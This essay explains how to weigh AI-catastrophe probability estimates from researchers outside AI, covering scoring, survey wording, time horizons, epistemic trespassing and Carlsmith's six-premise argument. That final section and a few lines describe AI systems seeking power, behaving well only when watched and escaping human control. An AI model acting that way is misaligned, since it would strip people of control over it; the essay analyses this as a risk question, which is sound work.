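# How to judge AI-risk estimates made by researchers from outside AI

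## Researchers from other fields and the risk estimates they give

An AI-risk estimate is someone's probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, often by a stated date. People who build AI systems give such estimates, and so do mathematicians, philosophers, economists, physicists and professional forecasters. The estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Doom usually means an existential catastrophe, either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects or power, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that speakers differ on what they include. Published figures range from a small fraction of 1% to 99.99%.

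For years these numbers circulated mostly among people who work on AI safety. They reached a wider public in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a lab can use a figure like that as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the labs took it as a warning serious enough to ground an aircraft.

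Suppose a physicist with a Nobel Prize puts the risk from AI at 20%. Readers can't look up whether the estimate is right, because the event hasn't happened and may never happen. Often they can't check the argument either, because the physicist gave none or because it depends on technical claims about how neural networks learn. They can then judge the estimate only by the prize, which is evidence of great ability at physics, and it isn't obvious how relevant that ability is to AI risk.

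Experts disagree about the risk, so readers can't rely on a consensus. In September 2026, the essayist Richard Hanania looked at a chart from 2022 in which experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100%, and asked what a non-expert is supposed to do with that.

### What kind of number it is

Many probabilities are counted frequencies. When an insurer gives a driver a 4% chance of an accident this year, the figure comes from records of similar drivers, about 4 in 100 of whom had an accident within a year. Nobody can count extinctions caused by AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this general difficulty the problem of the single case: a coin tossed only once lands heads either 100% or 0% of the time, whatever its bias, so the frequency of a one-off event is useless as a probability.

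A p(doom) is therefore a subjective probability, or degree of belief. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined degrees of belief through bets. You believe in an event to degree 10% if 10 pence is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Nobody could collect on a ticket for the end of the world, so philosophers ask only which price you regard as fair, whether or not you would trade. Some people have no single fair price. They might buy at 2 pence, refuse to sell below 30, and still say "10%" when a journalist asks. This is one way to understand the labs' shorthand.

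Degrees of belief have to obey the rules of probability, a requirement philosophers call coherence. Someone who gives extinction 10% and survival 95% would pay £1.05 for two tickets, one that pays £1 if humanity goes extinct and one that pays £1 if it survives, and would lose 5p whatever happens. But coherence is a very weak requirement. A person who gives extinction 0.01% and survival 99.99% is coherent, and so is a person who gives extinction 99.99% and survival 0.01%. To prefer one of these estimates, a reader needs something that connects the number to the world.

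### Why nobody can score it in the ordinary way

For most forecasts that something is a record of outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things given 20% happen about 20% of the time, the things given 70% about 70% of the time, and so on. The commonest overall measure comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In the form now usual, the Brier score is the average of

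(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who says 70% and then sees rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the day stays dry the score is 0.7² = 0.49.

Brier worked through ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts scored 0.095 on the modern scale (Brier's own figure was 0.19, because the original version added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain"). Forecasting 30% every time, which was the base rate (the share of cases in which the event happens), would have given a worse score of 0.21. Beating that score is evidence that the forecaster could tell which days were more likely to have rain. A longer series of 85 forecasts was poorly calibrated, as it rained only about half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more.

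One person might put the risk of human extinction at 10% and another at 1%. If humanity is still here at the deadline, their Brier scores (the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where 0 is perfect) are 0.01 and 0.0001. Both are close to perfect, and a single event can't show who had the better judgement. If humanity is extinct, the scores are 0.81 and 0.98, but nobody is left to calculate them. The lower estimate therefore scores better in every result anyone can record, even if 10% was the right thing to believe. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague experts, which was to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford drily observes that, for the death of all humans, waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic".

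One option is to forecast smaller disasters, which people can watch for. Tetlock now helps run a project that estimates the chance of AI causing losses of at least a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Another is to trust forecasters who have done well on other questions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that this approach fails. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe them, because skill at predicting elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

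Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument concerns rare events. A forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never goes below 1% will exaggerate every smaller risk, sometimes by a factor of thousands. They calculate that the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to reliably distinguish this forecaster from one who gives the true probabilities. They assume that the two answer different sets of questions, which adds a lot of noise. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far too many in practice. The argument matters when the dispute is between one in a hundred and one in a million. It has much less force against a person who says 30%, since ordinary scoring soon exposes a forecaster whose 30% events almost never happen. The worry about elections and aliens is more relevant to that person's estimate.

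### Reasoning from the details and reasoning from similar cases

If records can't settle the matter, a reader can still ask whether the number came from the details of the case itself or from how similar cases turned out. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes learning the difference in the 1970s, while leading a team that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After a year's work, everyone wrote down privately how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that none of the others had taken less than seven years or more than ten. The expert's own guess a few minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's, but the book took eight more years.

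The team had taken what Kahneman calls the inside view, projecting forward from their chapters and their plan. A forecaster taking the outside view ignores the details at first, finds a class of similar cases, starts from the base rate in that class and adjusts from there. Kahneman admits that the outside view's accuracy in this instance was a fluke. The argument for using it is a general one that doesn't rest on this instance, and it holds only if the reference class is well chosen.

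For AI, the difficulty is finding a suitable reference class. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, which suggests a starting estimate near zero, although any species able to check its own history would find that it had survived. Nearly every species that ever lived has died out, which suggests a higher estimate, at least over long periods. Narayanan and Kapoor review the classes people have tried, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, and conclude that none is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast this with asteroid risk, where astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones.

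Most estimates of AI catastrophe rest on the inside view, a story about how things would go with a number attached at the end. When Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their essay in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they stressed that no validated model or method supports the figures. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat a p(doom) like a weather forecast. But anybody who decides whether to worry, or how to vote on the matter, still acts on some rough probability, whether or not they write it down. The two computer scientists aim their conclusion at public policy, where governments owe people reasons, and say they don't object to such forecasts in principle.

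### Who counts as outside AI

An outside researcher is someone whose recognised expertise comes from a field other than building or studying AI systems. Expertise always covers some questions and not others, and philosophers have a neat way to write this down. In a definition of Bas van Fraassen's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a source *q* is an expert for you about a particular family of propositions if, for every proposition *A* in the family,

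*P*(*A* | *q*(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

You defer to a source about *A* if, on learning that the source gives *A* a probability of *x*, you would adopt *x* yourself. Many people defer to the local weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain, but few would do so about tax reform. The problem with deferring to a famous outsider's p(doom) is that the outsider became famous for work on a different set of questions.

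Many outside researchers have never worked on AI risk and depend on what others have written. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, is unusually frank about having started from a similar position. He says he is not an expert, had long thought far more about climate change than about AI risk, and until recently raised the sort of objections that make informed people roll their eyes. He also thinks that mathematicians' training suits them to contribute, and he may well be right.

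Jacob Tsimerman is a different case. He announced a move from mathematics to AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, and has since set up an institute for it. After a few years of full-time work on AI risk, someone who trained in another field may know the technical literature as well as people in the labs do. By then, a reader can learn much more from that person's recent work than from their old degree.

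AI engineers are also outsiders when they talk about politics, biology or war. An engineer who trains language models knows a lot about how they behave, but the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years also depends on whether governments would step in, how hard it is to make and spread a pathogen, and what armies would let software control. Readers can easily miss that the engineer is an outsider on those questions because of the job title.

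People move between these positions, sometimes within months. Gowers started reading seriously about the risk when he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's institute. A reader needs to know when somebody gave an estimate as well as who gave it, because the same person may have known much less a year earlier.

### Deferring to prestige and dismissing for lack of credentials

When people can't check a number, they tend to judge it by the name attached, trusting famous names too much and unknown names too little. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) found both errors when they sent reviewers the same finance paper and varied only the author's name. With no name on the paper, 48% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 23% when it carried a Nobel laureate's name and 65% when it carried a little-known researcher's. These reviewers worked in the field and had the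 whole argument in front of them, whereas a newspaper reader who sees only a percentage has far less to go on besides the name.

People defer to prestige even when they are given no argument. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, an article on the psychology of religion, describes a study in which people in many countries rated a profound-sounding statement. They found it more profound when the researchers credited it to a scientist rather than a guru, and the gap was widest among atheists.

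As for the opposite error, *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covered 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers when reviewers could see the authors' names. Conferences choose their own rules, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it is consistent with the harsh treatment of the unknown author in finance.

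In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) answered Hubinger partly by noting that Hubinger left college in 2019. He complained that people who make claims like Hubinger's are often young programmers without broad experience of biology, government or the ways complex systems fail. That inexperience matters if an estimate depends on biology or government, but a critic would have to show where it does, and a graduation date doesn't show that. Gold's stronger objection is that nobody has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinction, but it applies equally to an eminent sceptic who says 0.1% and an alarmed researcher who says 10%.

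Avoiding both errors takes several steps. The assessor first establishes exactly what the person claims, splits the claim into parts, and works out which parts the person's knowledge covers and whether skill from the home field carries over to the rest. The assessor next looks up the person's past forecasts and works out how much they should count. The assessor then tests the reasoning, compares the estimate with those of AI researchers and professional forecasters, and checks whether the people who agree reached their views independently. The assessor decides how much weight the estimate deserves only after these steps. The same steps apply whether the estimate is reassuring or frightening, and they apply to an AI researcher making claims about geopolitics as well as to a physicist making claims about AI.

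## Establishing exactly what the estimate says

A percentage in a headline usually leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it, and the missing details can change the number a hundredfold. The assessor should settle six questions before deciding whether an estimate is too high or too low:

1. Which event does the author mean?
2. By what date?
3. Does the number assume something, such as rapid progress in AI?
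4. Does it allow for the safeguards the author expects?
5. Is it the author's own estimate, a borrowed one or the output of a model?
6. Has the author already adjusted it towards other people's opinions?

Some authors answer these questions in the text around the number. Others have never thought about them, and their numbers are vaguer than they look.

### One panel's answers to different questions

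The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows how much the details matter, because its members answer several versions of the same question in one survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts about AI. Its co-authors include Tetlock and Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy.

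The panel's ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Members of the public also took part, as did superforecasters (generalists with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute, which runs the panel, asked for the chance of a global catastrophe caused directly by AI. It defined a global catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would now mean more than 800 million deaths. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

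| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute describes the difference in risk as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

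The median expert also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the public 35%. A journalist could therefore accurately report that experts put the danger from AI at 62%, 10% or 0.08%.

### Which event

The smaller disaster is very different from the end of civilisation. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from military systems. Someone could be nearly certain of such an event and still think extinction very unlikely.

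Thresholds that mix deaths with money need particular care. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The apparent conflict with LEAP is explained by the definition of catastrophic, which covers outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. Ordinary fraud could come close to the financial threshold. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In the rapid case, experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

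The assessor also needs to know what counts as AI causing the event. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, two people could expect the same number of deaths but give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because only one of them counts AI as the cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert in Wave 9 gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with the 10% for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI risks substantial in themselves.

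Some authors count a permanent loss of human power as doom even if few people die and everyone lives comfortably afterwards. LEAP's catastrophe question leaves this out, although Wave 9 asked separately about democracy. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. An author who puts doom at 20%, and mostly means people losing control of their future, may agree entirely with a forecaster who puts mass death at 2%.

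The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about both catastrophe and extinction, from all causes, by 2100. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert (a participant chosen for knowledge of the subject) gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The estimate for catastrophe was about three times the estimate for extinction among experts and nine times among superforecasters, so no single factor will convert one into the other.

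### By what date

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for one decade, while LEAP's 10% was for the rest of the century. To compare them, suppose that the risk is 10% in every decade. The chance of getting through one decade is then 0.9, and the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 are 7.4 decades, so the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54

or about 54%. (Simply adding up the decades would give 74%, which is too high, because each later 10% applies only if the earlier decades went well.) In the other direction, 10% by 2100 works out at about 1.4% per decade. Two people who both say "10%" can therefore differ sevenfold.

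The calculation is accurate only if the rate is constant, and there is little reason to expect that for AI. Much of the danger may come when people first build systems that could overpower them. Someone who gives a 10% chance that this goes fatally wrong within ten years, and thinks humanity will be safe if it goes well, should put the risk at 10% both by 2036 and by 2100.

Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the long-run figure. Suppose an economist thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% per decade or zero. The estimate for the first decade is still 10%, but the estimate for 74 years is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^7.4), or about 40%. It is lower because surviving the early decades would be evidence that the risk had been zero all along.

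LEAP's medians don't fit a constant rate either. In the rapid scenario, they imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. These rates are rough because the median answers for different dates may come from different people. The simplest remedy is to ask an author for probabilities at two dates, or look for them in the author's other writing, and use the conversion only as a last resort.

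### On what conditions, and with which safeguards

LEAP's 2% and 10% are conditional estimates, meaning that each gives the probability of a catastrophe if something else happens first. An unconditional estimate averages over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. If someone gives rapid progress a 25% chance, with a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2050 in that case and 1% otherwise, the unconditional estimate is

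0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

This happens to equal the experts' actual figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts their estimates, with no scenario assumed, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. An author who quotes only the rapid-progress figure leaves out the chance that progress isn't rapid.

People can easily drop the condition when they repeat an estimate. Wave 9 includes a 50% chance of the smaller harm event by 2035, but the institute had asked forecasters to assume that such an event happens at some point. Combined with the 62% chance of one by 2050, that implies an unconditional chance of roughly 31% by 2035.

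A conditional estimate isn't necessarily a claim about cause and effect. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this a known flaw in ordinary conditional forecasting. People who ask how the economy will do if the Democrats win usually want to know what the victory would cause. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may also have fierce competition and weak regulation. LEAP's 10% and 2% therefore don't show that slowing AI down, with everything else unchanged, would cut the risk by four-fifths.

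Safeguards are the condition authors most often leave unstated. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a discussion. The question was about advanced AI "developed unimpeded". Someone could answer 70% and still expect governments to prevent most of the danger. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave estimates both with and without mitigation, which is much more useful. Even with mitigation, they put several risks at 10% or more.

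LEAP's forecasters seem to have allowed for some safeguards, so a low estimate from them is a poor argument against regulation. Some wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before an event could kill 10% of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

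### Whose estimate it is

A philosopher who puts the risk at "around 2%" may have copied LEAP's median. That is fine if the philosopher names the source, but a reader who treats the philosopher's figure and the panel's as separate opinions is counting the same opinion twice.

The number may also come from a model, which can be anything from a few probabilities multiplied together to an AI system. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophes. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that every week each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and gives probabilities with a short rationale. The models may come across published human estimates as they search, so their forecasts aren't necessarily independent of those estimates.

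Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, when the institute tested them on conditional questions, they did significantly worse, and the experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement. An author who quotes the dashboard's estimate for rapid AI progress is relying on the forecasters' skill at conditional questions, which has less evidence behind it.

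An author's estimate can already take other people's estimates into account. Suppose an economist reads the arguments and arrives at 30%, learns that several well-informed colleagues say 2%, and announces 10%. Both 30% and 10% are reasonable to report, but the 10% already reflects the colleagues' views, so a reader who averages it with their 2% counts those views twice. It helps to ask what the author would have said without hearing anyone else's number.

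### Percentages, odds and very small probabilities

People's answers also depend on the format they are asked to use. The largest effect appeared when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates as part of the research for the 2022 tournament. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed respondents from the same sample ten reference events and then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a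 factor of 600,000.

Neither set of answers seems to be a considered opinion. The second set made extinction by AI a hundred times less likely than one person's death by lightning. The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Earlier research suggests that format has some effect of its own. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to convey "very unlikely but possible" might therefore write 5% when asked for a percentage and a number in the millions when asked to complete "1 in ...".

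Estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable even when the format stays the same. Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat such probabilities as zero, but give them far too much weight when asked to think about them. One remedy the institute considered was to ask whether a risk is larger or smaller than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

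The tournament's experts and superforecasters didn't take part in the odds experiment. One of the institute's employees thought the format had probably affected them less, because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but expertise in AI doesn't always prevent wording effects. AI researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave inconsistent answers to logically equivalent questions about dates.

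Many outside researchers are closer to the college graduates in this respect. A historian or a pure mathematician may never have had to distinguish a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-1,000,000 one at work, and "1%" may only be the smallest number that comes to mind. A sceptic's "one in a million" may also mean only "I don't take this seriously". This problem is less likely with a figure of 20% or 30%. For small numbers, the assessor should convert the estimate into odds, compare it with familiar risks and check whether it fits the author's other statements.

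### When the choice of scenarios shapes the answer

Even a carefully written question can mislead. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that LEAP's first survey asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 with no option for "none of these". In the slow scenario, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard thought this was far too ambitious for the slowest option and suspected that it raised respondents' expectations.

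One of the panel's researchers replied that respondents had to pick the scenario that *best matched* events, so "slow" included anything slower. The researcher added that the question wasn't meant to capture extreme possibilities, that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The reply is reasonably convincing for a question about which scenario is closest, but less so for Wave 9, where forecasters had to imagine slow progress and then estimate the risk. Most presumably pictured the capable assistant in the description, so the 2% is a poor guide to the risk if AI stopped improving altogether.

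Bouchard also caught a mistake in how the institute had reported the results. It had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, then presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a forecaster who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario should answer "30%" whether they are 51% or 99% sure. At least one forecaster admitted answering the wrong question. The institute had sensibly wanted a question it could score later, and it corrected the report after Bouchard and another critic pressed the point.

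### Restating the claim

Once the assessor has the answers, they fit into a template:

> On [date], [author] gave a probability of [number] that [event, with a threshold] will happen by [date], assuming [condition, or none] and [with or without] the safeguards the author expects. The number is [the author's own, borrowed from a named source, or the output of a named model], [before or after] adjusting for other people's opinions.

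If the author hasn't supplied a detail, the assessor should write "not stated" rather than guess. Take the imaginary physicist with the Nobel Prize, who puts the risk from AI at 20%. After a few follow-up questions, the claim might become:

> On 1 December 2026, the physicist gave a 20% probability that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period ending by 31 December 2050. This assumes that AI matches the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030 and that the safeguards the physicist expects are in place. The number is the physicist's own, before adjusting for other people's opinions.

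The physicist's 20% should now be compared with the LEAP experts' 5% for rapid progress by 2050, which makes it four times the median expert's estimate. Suppose the physicist also gives rapid progress a 30% chance and puts the risk without it at 2%. The unconditional estimate is then 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%, a little over a third of the number in the headline.

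## Dividing the question and matching its parts to the author's knowledge

Once the assessor knows exactly what an estimate means, the next step is to find out how much of it the author knows enough to judge. Most authors know a good deal about one part of the AI-risk question and not much about the rest. Philosophers use the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment on questions outside their expertise, and they disagree about how bad it is.

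### Epistemic trespassing

The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies, found no such effects and dismissed him as a crank, and Pauling accused them of fraud. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses him as a leading example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks the competence to judge well.

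Competence in this sense means having enough of the evidence that bears on a field's questions and enough skill to interpret it. Prizes and job titles are only signs of competence. A trespasser may lack the evidence, the skill or both, and it helps to know which. A statistician who has just started reading about neural networks may have most of the skills but few of the facts. A journalist who has covered AI for ten years may have heard of every experiment and still be unable to tell which ones were good.

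Pauling was obviously outside his field, but Ballantyne thinks trespassing is more common and harder to notice when answering a question well takes evidence or skills from more than one field. He calls these hybridized questions. For example, explaining the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who answers this question seems to be doing geology and may not notice that the answer also depends on the climate.

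People who realise they are in this position have a reason to lower their confidence, because they have formed a judgement without some of what it needed. Ballantyne doesn't say how much they should lower it. He objects only to people holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, not to their looking into those questions.

### What a trespasser can say in defence

Ballantyne considers three defences and thinks each works only occasionally.

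A trespasser can defend ignoring another field's work by saying that the field has nothing relevant to offer. Most people justify ignoring astrologers this way. A critic who dismisses AI safety research as pseudoscience is making the same defence, and it would be a good one if the charge were true. But the critic has to know the research fairly well to show that the charge is true, and someone who knows it that well is hardly an outsider.

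A researcher from outside AI can also defend an estimate by arguing that their own field settles the question. If a physicist could prove that no machine will ever out-think a person, nobody would need to ask what the physicist knew about economics. Such proofs are rare on questions that researchers in several fields still dispute.

Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that the trespasser's skills carry over. Many scientists believe they have learned to think critically and can apply that skill to any subject. The psychological evidence on whether skills transfer between distant fields is discouraging. Even when skills carry over, the trespasser still lacks the other field's evidence, so the defence also requires a lot of reading in that field.

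Someone with no defence still has sensible options. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. They can make a conditional claim. For example, an economist can say "if engineers can build such a system cheaply, most large firms will use it within five years" without having an opinion on whether engineers can. They can also work with people from the other field and let them test the answer, an arrangement that Ballantyne compares to a right of way across someone's land.

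### Critics of the idea

The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson, who advises hospitals on ethics, thinks experts are justified in crossing into other fields much more often than this suggests. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, and the blood specialist in charge of the patient refuses because the patient can't absorb enough nutrition for the transplant to work. The blood specialist has overruled an expert in another field, but has done so responsibly, because the two specialties overlap a great deal and the blood specialist knows more about this patient.

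Watson compares such experts to farmers with adjoining land, who visit each other without arousing suspicion. How much authority someone has in the next field depends on how far the two fields overlap on the problem at hand. Asking how far an author has gone outside their field is therefore more useful than asking only whether they have left it. Computer security, unlike Roman history, is close to the work of testing whether an AI system behaves well only when it is being watched. Watson also suggests that laypeople consult several experts from neighbouring fields who are free to disagree, but admits that this helps little when the problem is new and the experts are divided, as they were about Covid in 2020. AI risk is also a new problem on which experts are divided.

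The economics writer Noah Smith is more hostile. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* he asks who gets to draw the boundaries. Members of a field certify each other, and they can hold authority over a question for decades without having earned it. Smith's examples are string theorists, who kept promising that their theory would become testable, and the "freshwater" school of macroeconomists, who won Nobel Prizes for models that bore little resemblance to real economies. Critics from neighbouring fields did much to expose both groups publicly.

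The charge of lacking expertise has some force against everyone in the debate about AI risk. Chemists can demonstrate their expertise by producing a reaction, and AI engineers by building a model that works. Nobody can demonstrate expertise in this way on whether humanity could regain control of an escaped AI system, so no group of specialists has earned the right to exclude outsiders from that question.

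Smith also complains that Ballantyne counts the harms of trespassing and ignores the benefits. He cites a study in which researchers asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group was better at thinking of novel solutions for the other groups than for its own. This is a good reason to read an outsider's argument, since insiders can check a new idea once it is proposed. But the study measured novelty, not accuracy, so it gives little reason to accept an outsider's probability estimate.

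### Whether a disclaimer is enough

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes that experts who speak outside their field should say they aren't experts on the subject if the audience might think they are. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, tests this modest rule on a hard case.

In 1988 a Texas prisoner with HIV spat in a guard's face. Saliva doesn't transmit HIV, but a jury convicted the prisoner of attempted murder after hearing from four expert witnesses. Two of the prosecution's witnesses, a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, testified that a person could catch the virus by being spat on. The defence's witness, who ran a research programme on HIV, testified that nobody had ever shown this.

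Satta argues that a disclaimer wouldn't have fixed the problem. After hours of testimony, jurors remember that a witness was an expert but forget which answers came with a warning. Courts also admit expert witnesses only on subjects they know, so when a judge lets a witness keep talking, that is evidence of expertise. Satta thinks expert witnesses in court should say nothing outside their field.

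Newspapers have no such rule, and Satta accepts that a disclaimer may be enough in a television interview. The point about memory still seems to apply, because a headline has room for the prize and the percentage but seldom for the caveat. Gowers did what Gerken asks when he wrote that he was not an expert on AI risk. That disclaimer is honest and useful, but readers can't learn from it which of his reasons to discount. To find that out, somebody has to divide the estimate into its parts.

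### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to divide the question is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It examines one route to existential catastrophe by 2070, in which people build AI systems that seek power and then lose control of them. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

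The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The chance that all six are true is therefore

*P*(1) × *P*(2 | 1) × *P*(3 | 1 and 2) × … × *P*(6 | 1 to 5)

where the vertical line means "given". In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The table gives both sets of figures. Carlsmith doesn't assign the premises to fields, so the last column is only one reasonable way of doing it.

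| Premise (assuming those above it) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Fields that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% | Machine learning, chip engineering, economics |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | Economics, machine learning |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | Machine learning, security, philosophy |
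| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Machine learning, security, economics, political science |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | Security, political science, biology |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | Philosophy |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises.

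Some premises require knowledge of more fields than they seem to. Carlsmith's main doubt about Premise 2 is technical, although the premise sounds purely economic. Collections of specialised tools might do the work just as well without any single system that plans and understands power, and an economist can't easily tell whether they would.

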